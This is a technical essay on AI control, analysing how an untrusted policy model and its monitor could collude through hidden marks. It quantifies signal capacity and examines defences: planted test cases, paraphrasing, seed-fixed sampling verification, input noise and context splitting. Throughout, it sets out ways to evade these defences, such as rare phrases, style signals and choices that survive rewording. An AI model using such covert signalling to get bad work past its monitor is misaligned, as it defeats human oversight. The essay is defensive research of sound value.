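An overseer who doesn't know the convention tests the monitor by planting ordinary bad work. The chance that a planted sample sets off the signal is the frequency, in ordinary bad work, of the feature that serves as the signal. A phrase that appears in one such output in 1,000 therefore protects the monitor from these tests about as well as 10 bits of shared randomness. The policy still needs enough freedom in its output to include something that rare, but the two models can rely on a common habit instead of shared randomness.

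Limits on common randomness therefore help most when the overseer can work out the convention. Otherwise, the overseer has to restrict what the policy can write or find a way to test the monitor with marks the overseer does not understand.

### When the overseer copies the signal

Suppose the policy marks everything it writes so that the monitor can tell its outputs from planted ones. The overseer can copy the mark without knowing what it is, by adding a known fault to a real output and sending the result to the monitor. If the monitor passes faults in the policy's text that it flags in other text, something in the policy's text is influencing the verdict. The cause might be ordinary bias towards a familiar style, so the overseer would have to vary the text to find out.

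If the policy marks only its bad work, the overseer can't find the signal by altering good outputs. It needs an example of bad work that the monitor passed, perhaps from a later human audit. It can then keep the surrounding text and substitute a different fault.

To survive this kind of copying, the mark must depend on the work itself, so that changing the work invalidates the mark. This requires a larger shared secret. Maurer's 1999 paper also shows that a substitution succeeds with probability at least 2^(−H(K|C)), where H(K|C) is the opponent's remaining uncertainty about the key K after seeing a genuine message C. Key bits that protect against impersonation do not also protect against substitution, so the better of the two attacks succeeds with probability at least 2^(−H(K)/2). Keeping both success probabilities below 1 in 1,000 takes 20 secret bits instead of 10.

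*Authentication over Noisy Channels* proves that when the channel is noisy, the sender and receiver can use the whole key against both attacks at once, so ten bits would again be enough. But this gain depends on noise, and an overseer who stores the exact text of every output has a noiseless copy.

Sometimes the overseer can forge a signal without a marked output to copy. Maurer's 1997 paper considers an opponent who can use its own data to generate a substitute for X that has the same statistical relationship to Y as the real X. The receiver then cannot tell forged messages from genuine ones. An overseer with a complete log has X itself, so it meets this condition.

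In the earlier satellite example, the policy and the monitor could agree on a secret key even though the overseer, which only listened, had the most accurate copy. If the overseer can also insert messages, the key capacity drops to zero. The overseer's copy is imperfect but better than the policy's, so the overseer can add noise to it until it is statistically the same as the policy's. Maurer proves that, for repeated independent draws, the ability to insert messages either reduces the key capacity to zero or leaves it unchanged.

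These results assume that the overseer can work out how the policy turns X into a mark. A log of X does not guarantee that it can.

### What repeated use gives away

A mark becomes easier to find each time the policy reuses it. Suppose the overseer has a list of a million possible features, each of which appears independently in one ordinary output in 1,000. If an audit finds two marked outputs, about one unrelated feature will appear in both by chance. With three marked outputs, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any unrelated feature appears in all of them, so the mark will almost certainly be the only listed feature they share. The mark's rarity makes this search easier, although it also protects the mark from planted cases. The search fails if the feature is not on the list or if the mark changes between outputs.

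Changing the mark uses up shared secrets. If a sender uses one key for n messages, Maurer shows that a forger can succeed at some point with probability at least 2^(−H(K)/(n + 1)), where H(K) is the key's entropy in bits. A 128-bit token that both instances can read but that doesn't appear in the log could keep this probability below 1 in 1,000 for 11 messages. With a twelfth message, the probability is at least about 1 in 920. Cryptography can make a short key last much longer against an overseer with limited computing power.

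Repeated use of a mark only helps to catch a policy that has to collude repeatedly. A policy that needs to get one dangerous change past its monitor might use its mark once, and the change may already have caused harm by the time an audit finds the mark.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The case against relying on capacity limits starts from an old computer security problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use somebody else's program without it leaking the customer's data to its owner. The owner has to receive a bill, for instance, and the program could encode some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer with no evidence that anything has happened.

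Lampson advised customers who cannot remove such a channel to reduce its capacity as far as the program's usefulness allows. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this is much less effective when the program and its owner can both act strategically, because the harm depends on which information gets out, and capacity limits only the amount.

Suppose a bank's loan files contain thousands of bits about each applicant, and the channel can send one bit per file. An ordinary program with a flaw might leak an arbitrary bit, such as part of a postcode. A strategic program would choose the most damaging fact, perhaps whether the applicant is likely to default. Its owner also has to know which fact the bit refers to, but if the same fact is the obvious choice to both of them, the program can send the answer without using any capacity to identify the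 fact.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties do not have enough in common to single out the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most damaging fact they could choose.

Ordinary capacity reduction can meet the third condition if the harm is spread over many bits, as when a thief wants a whole database. With a monitor's verdict, the harm is concentrated in very few bits, since the policy only has to convey "pass this one".

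An overseer of untrusted models cannot assume the first condition, because it is worried that the policy may be strategic. The second is also doubtful when the policy and monitor are copies of one model, because copies often settle on the same focal points. Using a different model as the monitor may weaken this tendency. The overseer can still try to bring about the third condition by restricting the output.

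The third condition is too weak as stated. If a damaging fact is equally likely to be true or false, its entropy is 1 bit. A channel that flips each bit with probability 0.1 has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which satisfies the condition, yet the receiver still gets the right answer 90% of the time. Schroeder de Witt gives a safer standard elsewhere in the note, where he says that bounding harm would require a channel that carries almost no information about the damaging fact.

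### Does selection defeat the authentication bound?

The strategic confinement argument concerns how much the sender must explain, while the authentication bound concerns whether the receiver can trust the signal. In the loan example, the owner can act on an unreliable hint and lose little if it is wrong, but a monitor that acts on unreliable hints will pass planted cases and get caught. If the monitor already knows what the signal means, the policy doesn't have to explain it, but the signal still has to be rare enough for the monitor to trust it, so one bit is usually too few in this setting.

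Schroeder de Witt also argues that once agents can authenticate their messages, an overseer can no longer test for a hidden channel by posing as one of them. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor, but less so for an overseer that runs both models, which can give the policy tasks of its choosing and pass the outputs, with any genuine marks, to the monitor. Ordinary planted cases also remain useful, because the policy needs the extra bits to authenticate its messages so that a colluding monitor can pass these tests.

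Schroeder de Witt argues that more capable AI helps the colluders more than the overseer. The overseer's gains mostly go into reading messages, probing for channels and reducing capacity, but colluders can defeat reading with obfuscation, probing with authentication, and capacity reduction by choosing carefully what to send. The note is a conceptual argument without experiments, so it does not establish how large this imbalance is. It does give a good reason to limit the damage that any single "pass" can do, for instance by requiring separate approval for the most dangerous actions.

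The argument is strongest against limits on *average* capacity. Suppose the policy marks one output in 1,000 and the monitor recognises every mark. The average information per output is h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, but almost all of it comes from the marked outputs, each of which conveys about 10 bits. A proof that the monitor can receive at most 0.02 bits per output on average would therefore not rule out a perfectly reliable mark.

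A limit on each output is more useful. If every output could take only 32 forms, all equally common in unmarked work, then any mark would also appear in about one planted case in 32. A monitor that passed every marked output but was otherwise perfect would pass at least one of 100 planted cases about 96% of the time. The forms must be about equally common, because even a short output can take a rare form. If a model answers "yes" 999 times in 1,000 and "yes, certainly" once, its answers have an entropy of only 0.011 bits, but the longer answer is rare enough to serve as a 10-bit mark.

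## How much signal is left after the output is reworded or its sampling is fixed?

The policy's output is a channel to the monitor, and the overseer can narrow it without knowing the convention the two models use. Rewording the output before the monitor reads it removes signals in the choice of words. Fixing the random draws behind the output, and checking that the policy's text follows from them, removes signals that require a departure from the policy's normal behaviour. A signal in the substance of a normal answer can survive both defences. The information that still gets from policy to monitor after a defence is called the residual capacity.

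### The ideal paraphraser

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses rewording mainly to probe for hidden codes, but also works out what rewording can remove. An ideal paraphraser has no access to the information the policy is trying to send, and its output keeps the original text's meaning and depends on nothing else in that text. If two texts mean the same thing, the monitor cannot tell from the reworded version which of them the policy wrote.

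Let S be the information that the policy wants to send, T its text, M the meaning of that text and T′ the reworded text, all for a given task. Anyone who has the text also has its meaning, so the information in the text splits into two parts:

I(S;T) = I(S;M) + I(S;T|M)

The first term is the information in the choice of meaning, and the second is what the wording adds. Since T′ depends on T only through M, the data processing inequality gives

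I(S;T′) ≤ I(S;M) ≤ H(M).

An ideal paraphraser therefore removes the whole wording term. What survives is at most the entropy of the meaning given the task.

Suppose a user asks for an example of a mammal that hibernates, eight answers are equally acceptable, and the policy's reply has 20 places where either of two words would do. The policy can send the monitor up to 23 bits in this reply, 20 through the wording and 3 through the choice of animal. Ideal rewording removes the 20 bits in the wording but leaves the other 3, and rewording the reply again removes nothing more.

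Three bits would not protect a colluding monitor for long, because about one planted test case in eight would contain the signal by accident if the eight answers are equally common. But a long report involves many such choices, and four independent choices among eight options give 12 bits, more than the 10 or so needed for 1,000 planted cases. A rare but acceptable answer can also provide a longer signal than H(M), which is only an average.

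### The 2023 estimate

In an early experiment, Roger and Greenblatt (2023, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*) used several schemes to hide random messages in a model's answers, had another model reword the answers, and checked whether a decoder could still recover the messages. Before rewording, some schemes could hide many bits without a noticeable loss of quality. After rewording, almost all of the schemes transmitted fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

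For comparison, answers from the small open model Llama 2 7B to the same general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits in 1,274 bytes, or over 600 bits per kilobyte. Three bits is about 0.5% of that.

The estimate of 3 bits depended on favourable conditions. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read a hidden message and preserve it, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was weaker than GPT-4, the model that wrote the answers in most of the experiments. They used only two datasets, one of general instructions and one of maths questions, and described their own schemes as quite simple. They also assumed that the overseer penalises odd-looking answers. They left out schemes designed around the weaknesses of a particular paraphraser, because a developer could train the paraphraser after fixing the policy's weights.

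Other choices made hidden communication easier. The encoder and decoder agreed on a scheme in advance and could run ordinary programs as well as language models, which two separate instances with no preparation could not do.

Later researchers found signals that survive rewording, so the 2023 figure describes only the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tested and is not a general upper limit. Even if it held for every scheme, a 10-kilobyte report could carry 30 bits.

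The method of estimating capacity also matters. It uses how often the decoder recovered the whole message and assumes that the decoder otherwise learned nothing. By this formula, a 30-bit message that arrived intact once in 15 attempts would count as only about 1.6 bits per answer. If a policy relied on such a signal, the monitor would flag 14 out of 15 pieces of bad work but let through the fifteenth, which would carry a mark that planted cases would almost never contain by accident.

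### Where real paraphrasers fall short

A real paraphraser can leave some of the original wording in place, or it can change the meaning. Denamganaï measured both errors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on short remarks by sellers in a simulated market. The model failed to change the surface feature under test in 4 of the first 80 rewordings. In a later batch of 160, it changed the feature every time, but a judge rated the meaning as preserved in only 151 cases (94%). These rates are rough because the judge was the same model as the paraphraser, and in an earlier check it had recognised only 81% of pairs that did mean the same thing.

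To estimate how much signal survives incomplete rewording, suppose that each wording choice is between two equally good options, and that the paraphraser leaves a fixed share of the choices alone and redraws the rest at random. Each reworded choice is then a noisy copy of the original. If the paraphraser leaves 20% of the choices alone, the other 80% still match the original half the time, so ε, the share of choices that differ, is 0.4. The third column of the table assumes that the monitor cannot tell which choices were left alone, and the last column assumes that it can.

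| Choices left alone | ε | Choices needed for 10 bits, survivors unknown | Choices needed for 10 bits, survivors known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 53 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 344 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.475 | about 5,500 | 200 |

A paraphraser that leaves wording choices unchanged at random is a strong defence even if it misses one in twenty. It is much weaker if it always misses the same kinds of choice, because the monitor can then look for the signal in those. Tests of a paraphraser should measure how often each kind of feature survives, since an average over all features could hide a feature that always survives.

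Roger and Greenblatt explain why some features survive paraphrasing. A weak paraphraser may understand a text perfectly but be unable to write a good alternative. If the policy illustrates an abstract idea with a particular example, the paraphraser may be unable to produce another. It might also flag a large prime number in a cryptographic program as a possible hidden message but have no way to generate a replacement. In other cases, the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to identify what it can safely change.

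They also estimate how much leaks when the paraphraser can see hidden content but sometimes overlooks it. If the paraphraser and the decoder each notice an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other, about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits. A higher q helps both the paraphraser and the decoder, so the leak is small only when q is close to 1 or close to 0.

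The overseer can limit the policy's choice of what to say as well as how to say it. Roger and Greenblatt tried asking the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant to the question, which discards incidental content that a faithful rewording would preserve. They also suggest penalising unusual choices, such as using an obscure example of a phenomenon instead of the standard one. Both measures lower H(M), but they also penalise an honest policy that had a good reason for the obscure example.

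### A paraphraser that is a copy of the policy

The strongest available paraphraser may be another copy of the policy. It could rewrite the text well, but it would share any signalling convention in the policy's weights, so it could recognise the signal and restate it in different words. The data processing inequality guarantees only that I(S;T′) ≤ I(S;T), so the paraphrase could keep the whole signal.

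A misaligned copy that rewords the output might not need a signal from the policy. It reads the work, so it can notice a fault and add its own mark, which makes the policy's channel to the monitor irrelevant. The overseer has then moved the signalling from the policy to a second untrusted model.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that faithful rewordings can contain information about the model that wrote them. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

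The trained copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. The preference passed on just as well when the original sentences insulted the animal, with differences of 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles. Checking that a rewording is faithful therefore doesn't rule out that it carries information from the rewriter.

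This still falls short of a coordinating signal, because the copy acquired the preference by training on the data for ten passes, whereas a monitor has to pick up a signal by reading one output. Identifying one of five animals takes only 2.3 bits, so the experiment shows that some information gets through but not that the rate is high.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a preference for tigers. The preference transferred through a single direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An overseer with access to the weights might be able to look for such a direction even if nothing in the text looks suspicious.

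*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) also found that paraphrased training data often passed on a teacher's preferences to a student with the same base model. But the study paraphrased the prompts and kept the teacher's answers, so this is weak evidence about rewording a policy's output.

A different, weaker model is a safer paraphraser, but its weakness also makes it a worse writer. Gisler and colleagues note that the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if the best model that cannot hide signals is much weaker than the policy, rewording may reduce quality too much to be practical.

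### What rewording costs

After GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded GPT-4's answers to the maths questions, they kept nearly all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. On the general instructions, rewording reduced quality by 8%, measured by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the answers to those of an older model. Roger and Greenblatt expected little loss when a strong model's main contribution is an insight that a weaker one can restate, and more loss when the exact wording matters, as in poetry. At October 2023 prices, the rewording added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

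Code is harder to reword because it still has to work afterward, and a small change can break it. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls in a row. Their order may not matter, or the second may depend on a side effect of the first that only somebody who knows the whole codebase would notice. A cautious paraphraser therefore leaves the order alone. If a large program has 200 pairs of statements that could go in either order, up to 200 bits of signal remain.

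Ordinary software can remove some of this freedom without a language model. A formatter can standardise spacing, and other tools can rename variables or delete comments. These tools don't share the policy's conventions, and their output doesn't depend on the features they erase, so they are close to ideal for those features. But names and comments also help an honest monitor understand the program, so changing or deleting them may make it miss more faults.

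The overseer also has to decide which version to run. If it runs the reworded program, any mistake in the rewording becomes a bug in the product. If it runs the original and shows the monitor the reworded version, the paraphraser might remove a subtle flaw that the policy inserted. Even an honest monitor would then approve the reworded version, and the flawed original would run. Running the same tests on both versions would catch some of these differences, though tests tend to miss deliberately hidden flaws.

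Rewording also doesn't change the large decisions in a program, such as which algorithm or library to use. Twenty such decisions with four reasonable options each have up to 40 bits of entropy. Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that limit optional choices, which reduces this entropy.

### The entropy bound

Fixed sampling applies while the output is being generated. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random. Suppose the model gives "quick" a probability of 0.6 and "fast" 0.4. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "quick" if the number is below 0.6. If the overseer knows the number was 0.71, it knows the word should be "fast".

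The random draws used to sample the text come from a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An overseer who chooses the seed and keeps the prompt can therefore recompute the text.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain why this limits hidden messages in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. By Shannon's source coding theorem, a text cannot reliably hold more hidden bits than the entropy of the distribution it comes from. This limit averages 783 bits for the Llama 2 answers above. If the prompt, weights and seed are fixed and the arithmetic is exact, only one text is possible, so the entropy is zero and the text cannot carry any message that does not already follow from the prompt and the seed.

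A theorem from 2002 shows that, if standard cryptography is secure, someone who can choose freely among likely texts can in principle hide nearly as many bits as the text's min-entropy, and no efficient test of the text will detect it. Looking for odd statistics in the output therefore cannot replace control over how the text is sampled.

The overseer has to keep control of the sampling throughout. If the policy could generate n drafts and choose which one to submit, it could send up to log₂ n bits, even if every draft were a normal sample. Eight drafts would allow up to 3 bits, and 1,024 would allow up to 10. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries. The monitor should also get a separate seed, since using the same one would give the policy and monitor shared random bits.

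### Verifying the output

Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server that runs a model and tries to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers. A trusted verification server takes logged answers, recomputes the model's probabilities, applies the logged seed and checks whether the sampler could have drawn each token.

The recomputation is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens in parallel.

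An exact-match test could reject honest outputs, because two honest runs with the same seed can differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how busy the server is. In the example above, a draw of 0.5999 could produce either word if rounding moved the boundary slightly. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is under small numerical errors and accepts the plausible ones. If it accepts k tokens at some position, an attacker can send at most log₂ k bits there. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most that any scheme can send in the whole answer.

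Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, their likelihood estimate wrongly gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honestly drawn tokens, so they added a second check based on how highly the model had ranked the token. If a token failed the first check but was among, say, the eight highest-ranked, they counted it as suspicious and as a leak of at most 3 bits.

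For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

The same percentage is much less reassuring against collusion. A freely chosen token holds about 16 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits, or 40 bits over a 500-token answer. That is useless for stealing a terabyte but four times what a coordinating signal needs. The 40 bits are a worst case, since an attacker would have to exploit every ambiguous token perfectly.

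### The slack left by hardware

Rinberg and colleagues found that with a fixed seed, only about 2% of tokens were branching points, where rounding could change which token was chosen. If each allows two tokens, an attacker gets about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. They prove a limit close to this rate for an attacker who has limited computing time and whose partner doesn't know the seed. The proof assumes that branching points occur independently, and they caution that an attacker might find prompts with more of them.

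A stricter design reveals the random number for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token, so the attacker cannot plan around future branching points. The paper's formula for this case is too weak, because it treats a 98% chance of a random token as a 98% chance of a wrong one. With two possible tokens, a random one is right half the time, so the error rate is 49%. The limit is then about 0.0003 bits per token, so sending 10 bits would take roughly 35,000 tokens.

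Better control of the hardware also reduces the signal that can get through. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%. If 0.2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer allow two options, the choices between them can carry only about 1 bit. They also suggest that the sampler could settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would reduce the signal further.

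Short outputs are the hardest to check. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper on the verification method, reports that the token test reliably detects a misconfigured model in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but verifies only the batch as a whole, not each answer. A second test compares the model's internal activations, needs no common seed and can detect small deviations using a single token. However, an attacker can choose a text first and compute the activations afterwards, so matching activations only confirm that the model could have processed the text. *DiFR* recommends using both tests together.

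Spot checks can also miss collusion. If the policy tampers with 1% of its outputs, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But if the policy colludes only once, the sample will probably miss that output, so the overseer should verify every output that a serious decision depends on.

### Signals in the model's ordinary behaviour

Verification detects departures from what the model would normally write, so it can miss a policy that colludes because of its training. For example, the policy's weights might lead it to explain its code in one style when the code is sound and in another when it has inserted a flaw. The sampler would still draw correctly from the model's probabilities, the verifier would recompute the same probabilities from the same weights, and every token would match. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, since their scheme offers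 no defence when the leak is the model's intended behaviour.

The entropy bound is still correct here, but it limits what the text can reveal to a reader who already knows the prompt and the seed. Let S be 1 if the code contains a flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be the prompt, R the seed and T the text the monitor reads. Q and R determine the policy's whole output, including any flaw, so I(S;T|Q,R) = 0. But the monitor doesn't see R and may see only part of Q, so it is uncertain about S until it reads T, and I(S;T) can be a full bit. The style can therefore be a computationally secret signal, even though the overseer has the prompt, the seed and the weights.

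Fixed sampling is still useful against such a policy because an exact replay tests whether the log is complete. If both instances can read a token that is missing from the log and the policy uses it to choose a mark, a replay without the token gives different probabilities, and the output may not match. The mismatch can reveal a shared secret that the overseer didn't know about, if the mark changes enough of the text to stand out from rounding errors.

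Rewording complements verification because it can erase a difference in style whether or not that style is part of the model's normal behaviour. The overseer has to verify the original text before a paraphraser changes it. But if the policy signals through its choice among several acceptable solutions, the output passes verification and the choice survives rewording. The overseer can then only remove the choice, for example by specifying in advance which library to use or how to pick between equally good designs, and look more closely at any output that departs from the rule.

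## How much do input noise and split contexts remove?

The overseer can also act before the policy writes anything, by changing what the two instances read. It can add noise, so that the policy and the monitor get slightly different versions of the same material, or split the context, so that each reads some material the other doesn't. Noise low enough for an honest monitor to work with does little. A well-chosen split can remove every random bit the two instances share and the overseer lacks, sometimes with almost no downside.

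### The contraction factor

The data processing inequality guarantees that noise adds no information, but not how much it removes. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey sharper versions. Suppose software turns a file W into a noisy copy Y for the monitor. Let U be anything that is related to Y only through W, such as the policy's own copy of the file. The contraction factor η is the largest possible value of I(U;Y)/I(U;W), so

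I(U;Y) ≤ η × I(U;W).

If η is below 1, the noise destroys at least a fraction 1 − η of the information that reaches it, by the strong data processing inequality. For one bit that flips with probability δ, η is (1 − 2δ)², or 0.64 at δ = 0.1.

The square appears because flipping one of two bits with probability δ multiplies their correlation by 1 − 2δ, and for weakly related bits the mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. Strongly related bits lose a larger share of their mutual information. For example, flipping one of two identical fair bits with 10% probability leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information, below the limit of 0.64.

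If the software adds independent noise to both copies, the correlations multiply. With a 10% error on each side, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two bits then differ with probability ε = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and their mutual information is 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits. An 18% error in one copy would have the same effect, so the overseer can add noise only to the side it harms less.

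Silently changing symbols removes more information than blanking out the same share of them. If the software blanks out a share δ of the symbols, exactly 1 − δ of the information remains. It would have to blank out 36% of the symbols to match the contraction factor of flipping 10% of them. But silent changes may mislead an honest monitor, which could see a gap and allow for it.

If there are two inputs that the noise can never confuse, the factor is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Software that misspells ordinary words but leaves file names alone has this weakness, because inputs with different file names can still be told apart.

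Material can also reach the monitor by several routes. Polyanskiy and Wu treat each noisy step as a gate that is open with probability η, and prove that the fraction of information reaching the monitor is at most the probability that at least one route from the source has all its gates open. At η = 0.64, two noisy steps in a row let through at most 41% of the information, while two parallel routes with one noisy step each can let through up to 87%. Adding noise to a file is therefore much less effective if the same details also appear in a bug report that the monitor reads.

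### Exact agreement and correlation

Noise reduces exact agreement far more than it reduces mutual information. The table is for software that adds the same level of independent noise to both views. The fourth column uses Bogdanov and Mossel's limit, and the last column gives the minimum length of a mark with 10 bits of information.

| Noise on each view | ε | Mutual information per symbol (bits) | Best chance that two 100-bit strings match exactly | Minimum symbols for a 10-bit mark |
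|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.86 | 25% | 12 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.55 | 1 in 1,400 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1 in 4 million | 32 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.10 | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | 105 |

Exact agreement matters if the two instances need an identical string, such as a cryptographic key. For a monitor that only checks whether a mark resembles its own copy, mutual information is the relevant measure, and the policy can compensate for noise by using a longer mark. If noise corrupts 20% of the symbols in each view, the mark still needs only about 105 symbols, or perhaps twice that for a simple counting test, and a medium-sized program has room for that many.

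Adding 5% noise roughly doubles the length of the mark, but an overseer who measured how often two instances produce the same long string would conclude that the noise had solved the problem.

### Why long prompts offset noise

Mutual information adds up over independent symbols, as Sudan and colleagues note, so 10,000 symbols with 20% noise on each side still have about 960 bits of mutual information.

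Repetition helps the two instances further. Suppose a prompt states the same yes-or-no fact several times, and the software garbles each mention independently with probability 0.1. The majority of three mentions is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of nine 99.9%. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the contraction factor for a block of n bits approaches 1 exponentially in n. At δ = 0.1, the difference between the factor and 1 shrinks roughly like 0.6ⁿ.

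Extra noisy pairs do not help in this way, because each concerns a new random bit. A real prompt, however, may repeat a project's name on every page.

Noise is even weaker on a file the policy wrote, because the policy can choose how much to repeat. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that good error-correcting codes carry nearly all of a message through a noisy channel if the rate stays below the channel's capacity, which is 0.53 bits per symbol at 10% noise. If both instances read a file that the policy can edit, the overseer should remove the file from one instance's view instead of adding noise to it.

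Useful noise also has to leave the task intact. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested four kinds of surface change on items from six benchmarks. A GPT-5 judge, which agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, found that only 5 of 2,400 changed items had lost information needed for the answer. Such changes preserve a task's topic and difficulty, so both instances can still use these to coordinate. The overseer can see them too, but the instances could have a convention of colluding only on, say, tasks about encryption, and planted cases on other topics would not reveal this collusion.

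### How to draw the noise

The software has to add noise to the two copies separately. Garbling a document once for both instances and logging only the original is worse than adding no noise. If the software flips 10% of the bits in a 1,000-bit document, for example, both instances see the same garbled version, but the overseer's record leaves about 469 bits of uncertainty about it. The instances therefore share a secret of about 469 bits that they wouldn't have without the noise.

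Adding noise separately to each copy removes this problem. The two copies are then independent given the original, so the overseer only needs to log the original.

Neither the policy nor the monitor should be able to find out what noise was applied. A monitor that can read the list of flipped positions can flip them back, and a policy that knows how the software altered the monitor's copy can fit its mark to that copy. The noise also has to change from task to task, because a fixed rule, such as always swapping the same two file names, removes no information for a model that learned the rule in training.

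But if an instance reads the same file twice, the software should add the same noise both times. Otherwise the instance gets a new noisy copy with each reading and can take a majority vote over the copies to reduce the noise.

Software that can add noise to a file can usually also log it. Logging lets the overseer see what the two instances share without making the monitor's work harder. Noise is therefore mainly useful as an extra precaution when the log is complete but the overseer may not be able to work out the convention from it.

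### Splitting the context

Suppose the policy reads A and B, the monitor reads B and C, and the three pieces are independent. Then

I(X;Y) = [H(A) + H(B)] + [H(B) + H(C)] − [H(A) + H(B) + H(C)] = H(B).

The two instances share an amount of information exactly equal to the entropy of B, and they can use all of it without exchanging a message. The overseer lacks H(B|Z) of this information, provided that its records describe each piece separately.

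In an invented example, a coding task involves three sources, each containing some random bits in details such as times, file names and process numbers.

| Source | Random bits | Bits missing from the overseer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 40 | 0 |
| Repository (the project's files) | 200 | 24, in the names of temporary files |
| Log file from a test run | 60 | 16, in memory addresses |

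The overseer can divide these sources in several ways.

| Policy reads | Monitor reads | Bits shared | Shared bits that the overseer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 300 | 40 |
| Description and repository | Repository and log file | 200 | 24 |
| Description and repository | Repository without temporary files, and log file | 176 | 0 |
| Description and repository | Log file | 0 | 0 |

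The split in the second row removes a third of the shared bits but leaves 24 secret ones, more than twice what a 10-bit mark needs. Removing the temporary files from the monitor's view takes away those 24 bits, which matter most for collusion and which an honest monitor hardly needs. In the last row the two instances share nothing, but the monitor can no longer see the code it needs to judge the change.

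Real sources are rarely independent. The log file from a test run probably names files in the repository, so a monitor that reads only the log file would still share some information with the policy.

Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate (2019), in *Coordination Through Shared Randomness*, study a general model in which each party sees some subset of several independent random sources. One of their observations shows a weakness in context splitting. Suppose the policy sees a random string A, the monitor sees another string C, and a coordinator sees both. If the coordinator sends everyone A XOR C, a string with a 1 wherever the two differ, the policy can work out C and the monitor can work out A. Each bit the coordinator sends gives them two bits in common. In a review system, the coordinator could be a third model that summarises the project for both instances, so the overseer also has to restrict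 what that model reads or writes.

An overseer with two monitors can take three files and withhold a different one from the policy and from each monitor. Kurri and colleagues call this pattern "randomness-on-the-forehead", after a party at which each guest sees every hat except their own. Every pair of instances shares one file, but no file is common to all three. If both monitors must pass the work, the policy can't rely on one file for a mark that both would recognise, so it would need two marks.

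### Separation in current systems

Agent systems offer little separation of this kind by default. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that the agents it studied had no deliberate isolation policy and that their successive tools shared one context. It proposes giving each operation only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs, much as an operating system keeps programs apart.

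*HyMem* (2026) keeps planning, tool use and memory in separate contexts and passes only fixed-format messages between them. It defines the intended boundary using conditional mutual information. But its purpose is to keep long tasks manageable, so it is evidence that separation is practical, not that separation prevents collusion. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, describes isolation between agents as less systematically studied than attacks through users or the environment.

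### What splitting leaves

Splitting the context does not change the weights, so two copies that carry the same fixed convention can follow it even when H(B) is zero. A split might make a convention harder to apply if the convention depends on details that only one instance can see, but the two could still settle on a focal point in the output.

The monitor also has to read the output, which can reveal much of what the overseer withheld. From a program that calculates sick pay, for example, the monitor can infer a good deal about the task description. The policy could even quote A. The overseer would see the quotation too, so it wouldn't be a secret between the two instances, but it would give them common material to which they could apply a fixed convention.

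### What a narrower view costs the monitor

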